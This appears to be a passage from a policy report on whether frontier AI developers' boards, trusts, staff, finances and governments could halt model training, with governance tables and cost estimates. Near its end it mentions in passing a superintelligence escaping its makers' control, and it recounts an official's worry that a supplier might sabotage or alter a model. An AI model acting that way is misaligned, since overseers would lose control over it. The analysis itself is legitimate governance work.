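The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of California, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement mentions releases but not training runs, and halting a release does little to slow research, as explained earlier. The committee could argue that a pause in training is also a safety measure, but it would be better to settle that before an emergency.

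The Foundation's full board has broader power because it can replace company directors who refuse to stop. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. Two features reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board and attended the company's meetings as an observer. The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

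### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the board. The seven founders jointly own a separate company that holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters.

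| Who | What they control | Could they stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Daily work | Yes, immediately |
| Board of seven | The chief executive | Yes, by a vote |
| Trust | Election and removal of four directors | Only by choosing directors who would |
| Founders' company | Election of the other three directors; 50.1% of general votes | Only through its directors, though founders also run the company |
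| Employees | Votes on a few limited matters | Not by voting |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | No |

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the board refused to halt, the trustees would have to remove directors, find new ones and wait for them to vote. That could take weeks, which might be too slow for the most urgent dangers. Press accounts sometimes make the trust sound stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss article drawn from the Wall Street Journal, describes it as able to stop company decisions.

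The trust also lacked a majority shortly before the listing, when it had filled only three of its four board seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The other three directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted a halt and the other three had not. The trust's fourth seat was still empty in late October.

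The trust can fill the seat, but the board has a check on one of the trust's four choices. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one designated director, or that director's removal without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

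Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees' backgrounds matter less if evaluators who understand the models report to them directly. Even if others find the evidence of danger, trustees have to recognise when executives are explaining it away.

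The founders' control could help or hinder a halt. If Amodei and the other founders wanted to stop, public shareholders could not outvote them, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would give its directors some protection against lawsuits. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and on paper it would. But if the founders wanted to continue, only the trust's directors would have the votes to stop them from inside the company.

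This balance will change as the founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the special share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. A split among the founders over a halt could therefore hand the general vote to investors, although the trust would still choose most of the directors.

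### A division of a larger company

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can hold back his division's work, but Google's chief executive can overrule him. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

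If Alphabet's leaders agreed to a halt, it could be hard to reverse. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so outside investors could not force a reversal. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it could stop a run without asking a supplier. But if those leaders opposed a halt, nobody inside DeepMind would have the legal means to make one last. A planner in a division like DeepMind should get a written delegation from the parent company that states what the division can stop and how long the halt can last before anyone above the division may intervene.

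### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

OpenAI's board had about as strong a legal position as a board can have. It ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no seat or vote on it. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, and they didn't need shareholder approval. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

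In practice, the board's position was much weaker. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal.

Two things made the threat credible. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his ally Greg Brockman to lead a new research group, along with any colleagues who followed, so employees could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis put in doubt an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price valuing OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Nobody can separate this motive from loyalty to Altman, or from anger at a board that gave one vague reason and little further explanation.

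Microsoft's position also shows why Yudkowsky asked for closure. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Microsoft could continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared. If the board had held out, it might have kept legal control of a company with few employees while its former employees built the same models elsewhere.

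When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it did not order anyone to stop training a model, so the dismissal was not a failed safety halt. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety oversight was part of the dispute.

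An actual halt might go better, because it need not remove a popular chief executive and the board could show employees the evidence that alarmed it. But it would still threaten the value of employees' shares, and rivals would still be hiring. A board that expects to order a halt over management's objections should therefore prepare an explanation it can publish the same day and choose an interim chief executive who will keep the halt in place. It also needs to know whether its cloud supplier could lawfully continue work on the models.

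The newer structures, OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, still have this weakness because neither can make researchers stay. At Anthropic, employees might even get a formal vote on one of the directors involved.

### Staff who agree to stop together

The employees who defeated OpenAI's board could also stop a project whose leaders wanted to continue. A single researcher who refuses to work, however, risks a career and barely slows the company. A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough employees of every frontier developer signed too.

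The proposal would start with a survey of what terms researchers might accept. If enough were interested, a secure website would verify where each signatory worked and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish a running total for each company, without naming the company, so that signatories could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. People could honour the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

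The pledge is a conditional commitment, which suits a stag hunt. It would also show more than the employees' petition of summer 2026, because signing a petition costs little and walking out could cost a job. But nobody had launched it when the proposal appeared, and the obstacles are serious:

- Foreign researchers on work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some of them now have permanent residence or citizenship.
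- The organisers have no risk-free way to check that someone works at a company without alerting the employer.
- Researchers in China might face penalties well beyond losing a job.

The pledge is especially fragile because it requires every company to take part, and its suggested list includes Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the three leaders. If the threshold were 100 signatures per company, and 400 people signed at OpenAI, 300 at Anthropic and only 60 at DeepSeek, nobody would stop. A staged version would be more likely to start. Staff at the three leading companies could agree to stop for one month if colleagues at the other two did, and for longer if the remaining companies joined.

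A commenter on the proposal warned that progress may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Once AI systems can keep a research programme going without most of the staff, a walkout will no longer stop it, so staff who want the power to stop it have reason to organise early.

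### Leaving, or staying to refuse

Some employees have resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

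Resignations deprive a company of skill and of the reassurance that worried experts still work there. They can also inform the public, and attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's departure. The usual objection is that resignations remove the cautious people. If a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom would refuse to train a model they thought dangerous, and those 100 resign this year, the company has time to replace them before the dangerous model arrives, and nobody will be left to refuse. People who resign would also have to withdraw from a conditional pledge, because it counts only current employees.

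This reply assumes that the people who stay would refuse. While they stay, they help build the technology, their shares become more valuable, and each step looks only slightly worse than the last. If they never refuse, staying does little except speed up the work. Someone who stays in order to slow or halt the work should write down what would make them refuse to continue, and give a copy to a person who will hold them to it. The case for staying is stronger for someone in charge of security or safety testing, who can block a dangerous step directly, than for a capability researcher whose main contribution is to make the next model better.

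A company that wants to keep its cautious staff can make it safer for them to refuse work. US law offers them little help, because the right to refuse dangerous work protects an individual who reasonably fears serious injury and doesn't extend to stopping a whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative can argue the case so the employee stays anonymous. An AI company could also halt the disputed work until the panel decides, set a deadline of a few days for the decision, and ensure that nobody loses pay or shares for objecting in good faith.

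## Preparing the money and contracts for a halt

A board with the authority to order a halt may not use it if the directors think the company can't afford one. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, or a long delay between training and releasing a model. Its partners would meanwhile keep access to the models they already had.

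The financial promise seems to have lapsed when Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Since April 2026, the policy has stated only that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. That freedom is of little use to a company that can pay for its contracts only by growing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had no equivalent promise.

### How competition reaches the budget

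About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

The summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how customers react to a better rival product. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter, then rose 47 per cent in the third, to $16.96 billion. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to Anthropic's models being temporarily weaker than OpenAI's, though the season may also have contributed. A long halt would probably do more damage than one weak quarter, because the company would have no new model to release in response.

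Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers. It has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Payments due in the 12 months after 30 September come to $69.8 billion (AdValorem, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026). Roughly $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

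The bills also grow. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030. The first year accounts for $69.8 billion of that, and the rest averages roughly $110 billion a year. Sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic can't meet its commitments for long just by keeping its current customers.

Investors have also paid for growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November, it sold 956 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus puts recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan and includes a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A halt in AI research would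 stop the work those investors are counting on.

Some of the funding also depends on computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and expires 30 months after the listing. A halt alone wouldn't end the facility, but if Anthropic asked Amazon to postpone deliveries to save money, it might delay its own access to the loan.

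Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's listing created many new shareholders who would dislike a long halt, but it also brought in cash that could pay for one. The founders' special share keeps the new shareholders from outvoting them. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 11 days after trading began.

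OpenAI is in a more awkward position. Parekh expects it to list its shares next year, so a halt before then could reduce what it raises. Its draft filing is still confidential, and the public figures are much rougher than Anthropic's. In November 2025, when OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

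A contract can unintentionally turn a rival's product into pressure on safety. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul jet. The next summer American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an all-new aircraft, but within weeks it chose the quicker option of fitting new engines to its existing 737, creating the 737 MAX.

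The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that competition with the A320neo had put the programme under tremendous financial pressure to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Boeing staff worried that regulators might require more training if MCAS was described as a new function, so they played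 MCAS down.

The inquiry also documented that in the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, asked the head of the programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson said the armed forces had stopped work over less. By his account, the programme head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation, and the line kept running. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and the response to its failures, so nobody has shown that stopping the line would have prevented them.

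The committee's majority staff wrote the report, and they could not know what Boeing would have done without Airbus. Aviation also has regulators who can ground an aircraft. They kept the MAX out of service for about 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. An AI developer might never face such a correction, or might face one only after an irreversible disaster. The Southwest clause is the most useful part of the comparison because it put a price on a precaution years before anyone knew how badly pilots would need it. An AI company should search its own contracts for similar terms, such as a penalty for delivering a model late.

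### What directors may put ahead of profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

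Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't rank the three. Directors may order a halt that costs shareholders billions, provided they consider those losses, are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a reasonable person could approve. The law equally protects a board that considers the danger and carries on, so it permits a halt without requiring one. People endangered by a model can't sue over how directors balance these interests. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

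Directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion to halt a project, since they can argue that a catastrophe would ruin shareholders too. That argument is weaker if the halt mainly benefits everyone else. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled that the directors who controlled Craigslist could not defend a policy openly intended not to maximise the company's value for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't have this problem. OpenAI's directors must go further and disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

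### What a six-week and a six-month halt would cost

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the financial effect if the company stopped all capability research and training but kept selling its existing models. Such a halt would be a much larger step than November's delay.

- **Computing.** The $69.8 billion due over a year is about $1.34 billion a week. Assume that 60 per cent of this capacity stands idle, close to the share that Larsen and Dean's illustrative company spends on capability research.
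- **Sales.** Third-quarter revenue was about $1.30 billion a week. Assume that sales fall short of this by an average of 5 per cent during a six-week halt and 25 per cent during a six-month one. Both figures are guesses.
- **Margin.** Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion on $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, so each lost dollar of sales costs about 85 cents.
- **Reserves.** Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. The lower figure plus the $79 billion from the share sale makes about $200 billion.

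| | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $4.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Lost margin | $0.3 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Total | $5.2 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Share of reserves | 2.6% | 14% |

The total somewhat overstates the loss because it counts part of it twice. The idle chips would have been used to build better models, and some of the lost sales are sales of those models. Anthropic would also owe the money for the idle computing anyway, so that part of the total is waste rather than extra spending.

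Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.2 billion | $28 billion |
| Only 30% of computing stands idle | $2.7 billion | $18 billion |
| Freed chips replace short-term rentals | $2.9 billion | $18 billion |
| Sales fall short by twice as much | $5.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Sales stay flat when they would have grown 45% a quarter | $5.4 billion | $35 billion |

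The cost of a six-week halt depends almost entirely on what happens to the chips. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year ones. If it could let those rentals lapse and use its idle training chips instead, it would recover almost half the cost of the halt. This assumes that the chips are interchangeable and that the rentals end at the right time, which won't always be true.

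Customers matter much more in a six-month halt, and the table leaves out whether they come back, which matters most. Anthropic could easily survive six months, since its reserves would cover the first year's commitments almost three times over even with no revenue. But if the halt left its sales stuck at $68 billion a year, it would face much larger bills from late 2027 and eventually run out of money. Its directors would have good reason to worry about this even if the halt itself cost little.

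### Paying for flexibility in advance

The simplest preparation is a reserve. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would need to set aside about $28 billion for a six-month halt. If investing that money in the business would earn six percentage points more than holding government debt, the reserve would cost about $1.7 billion a year in forgone returns. The reserve should be hard to spend on anything else, because a company racing for computing power will be under pressure to spend any spare cash. The board could require a supermajority vote to use it for anything except a halt.

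A right to cancel computing contracts is of limited use in a short halt, and it is a risk when the supplier has it too. According to InterCapital, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Even if Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-week halt, the halt would end before the contract did. SpaceX also owns xAI, a direct competitor, and could cancel to leave Anthropic short of chips. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

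Such flexibility is also expensive. If Anthropic paid 20 per cent extra for the right to exit contracts for a quarter of its computing on 90 days' notice, it would spend about $3.5 billion more a year. In a six-month halt, the clause would save three months of payments, or about $5.2 billion. It would pay for itself only if Anthropic expected a halt that long in about two years out of three.

It is probably cheaper to secure the right to use the same chips for something else. Safety research can use some of them, and serving customers could occupy many more. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity Anthropic has contracted from the capacity that is powered and online, and warns that delays could force it to limit usage. While chips are that scarce, a company that halts training should be able to sell the use of the chips it frees. It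 would need to check beforehand that its training clusters can serve customers efficiently, and pay for any changes.

Reselling chips needs more care, because the most eager buyer may be a rival that wants to train a larger model, and selling to it could speed up the race. A resale clause should therefore exclude other frontier developers. This will lower the resale price, and the supplier may want a fee for agreeing to the clause.

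A developer can promise customers a level of service without promising a new model by a certain date. It can also sell more multi-year contracts with minimum spending, as Anthropic has been doing in exchange for discounts. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, equal to roughly eight weeks of third-quarter sales. If the discount averaged 10 per cent, it would cost the company about $1.1 billion. The contracts wouldn't guarantee that customers renew, but they would give the company time to finish a short halt before customers could leave.

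A company can preserve most of its income during a halt by continuing to sell older models, which cost about 15 cents to serve per dollar of sales. This works only if those models are safe to sell. If the newest model is dangerous, the company must withdraw it and go back to the previous one. It should therefore keep the previous generation running, with enough capacity to take over the traffic, and encourage important customers to test their software on it.

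Finally, investors should know before they buy shares that the company may halt development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damages too large for the insurance industry. But Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treated pacing as something the whole industry must do together. Five weeks after that first filing, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. The shares rose on the news, so shareholders had little reason to complain. If a halt lasted longer and the share price fell, they might say the company had misled them.

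A clearer notice would state which conditions could lead to a halt, how long a halt the company has prepared for, and roughly what it would cost. If such a notice had lowered the price of Anthropic's shares by 1 per cent, the company would have raised about $0.8 billion less. In return, people who can't accept a halt would have had a reason not to buy, and directors could cite the notice when defending a decision to halt. OpenAI can still include such a notice in its prospectus.

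## Preparing for military demand and government orders

Even if a company can afford to halt, its government may not allow it. A government can also force a company to halt within hours. In 2026 the United States threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models on military terms, and less than four months later it made the company withdraw two models.

### How a state can push a project on

| Power | What it can require | Main limit |
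|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | The work the company agreed to do | The company can decline the next contract |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Accepting government orders and filling them first | It may not cover training a new model |
| Exclusion from procurement | Nothing directly, but it costs the company sales | The company may prefer to lose the sales |
| Direct control | Any work the staff will do | The President probably needs an act of Congress |

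Defence contracts tend to favour the government. Under a standard US clause, officials can order a contractor to stop work for up to 90 days. The contractor has no matching right and must usually keep working even during a contract dispute.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other business. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so a planner should check whether they are in force.

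The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A developer could argue that the government may buy its existing model but can't make it train a new one or a version without safeguards. No court has decided this, and the argument may not stop a determined president. In March 2020, Donald Trump used the act to press General Motors into making ventilators, which it had never sold, though it was already preparing to make them.

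Direct control is rarer. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Congress could grant that authority, as it did for the railways in the First World War. A government could also start its own project and hire the companies' staff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence in 2024.

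### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the emails, public posts and memoranda from the dispute.

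In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with surveillance data. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats Claude as essential even though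 the first treats it as too risky to use.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men still expected Anthropic to serve the military for up to six more months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that time. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

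Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. News reports linked the executive's question to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

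Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't do what Michael feared, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Changing the model means training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged replacement.

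### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two procurement laws.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
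| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Removed that designation and the wider bans | Kept Claude out of the department's supply chain |

Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make military contractors boycott the company. The department remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

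In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have had good intentions for the restrictions. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber".

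Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant subversion and deception, and that a company openly enforcing its own contract had committed neither. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, defends the government's position, arguing that a company can decline the military's business but can't become embedded in its systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

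According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic was still excluded under the 2018 law but free of the wider bans.

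### What a developer that wants to stop can learn from the dispute

Anthropic wanted to restrict two uses of its models but keep supplying and improving them, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a halt.

Anthropic's case suggests that an offer to leave quietly may not be enough. The company told the court that the government's actions, if reinstated, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. With sales of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic could survive that. Losing its computing power would be much worse. Amazon and Google, which supply it, are also military contractors, and Hegseth's directive, read literally, barred them from doing business with Anthropic. Judge Lin's ruling against that boycott is therefore probably the most important part of the case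 for a developer planning a halt.

If Anthropic stopped all training, the military's copies of Claude would keep working. The department would only miss later improvements, and it could buy those from a rival, as it did within hours in February. The government therefore has less reason to compel any one company to keep training, but a company acting alone also can't do much to slow the military's use of AI.

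It is uncertain whether officials could treat a halt itself as a supply chain risk. A developer that stops making new versions doesn't change the ones it has delivered, so a halt seems to fall outside even the majority's broad definition. But the judges also gave weight to the military's need for updates, and a department could argue that a supplier is unreliable if it might stop. The Defense Production Act remains untested here because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

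### The order to withdraw two models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

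Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and objected that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government let it restore both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

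The order stopped two releases within hours, and no company's own procedure is publicly known to have done the same. It didn't directly stop training, though barring foreign staff from the newest models could slow research considerably. It applied to only one company, so customers could switch to its competitors. An order binding every developer would remove that disadvantage, and several bills before Congress would allow one.

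Contracts usually excuse a delay that a government imposes but not a voluntary one, so a board that wants to stop work might invite a government order to stop. The board would then lose control over which work stops and when it resumes. It is safer to negotiate contracts that also excuse a voluntary halt.

Planners should also prepare for the clause about foreign employees. If everyone who understands the monitoring system is a foreign national, an order like this one would lock them out just when the company needs them. Each essential safety and security job should therefore have a deputy who could keep access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies should consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such a check might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

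### The argument that a slowdown hands China the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for staying ahead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far more advanced weapons quickly routed a large Iraqi army. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a very large lead in technology. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, a country six months behind is behind by five years of progress at the old pace.

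On this view, people who care about safety should want the United States to have a big enough lead to allow time for precautions. If the United States slows down now, it may have no lead left when models become really dangerous, and a Chinese government that never agreed to slow down could set the terms for everyone.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can also win by supplying the models that everyone else builds on. Users downloaded the Chinese open-weight model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would make American open-weight models impractical, because the plan requires an owner who can withdraw a model. Much of the developing world might then depend on Chinese AI even if the best American models stayed ahead.

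The argument is strong if three things are true: China will press on regardless, the winner will be able to control what it builds, and a short lead will bring lasting power. Its critics dispute all three.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three risks: the rival may win it, it may provoke a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting AI. The third risk changes the case for racing because a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control threatens Americans and Chinese alike. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could push it into racing. This is their weakest point as a guide to policy, because China could change course quickly and outsiders might not notice. If China does race, American restraint alone still leaves everyone exposed to a careless Chinese project.

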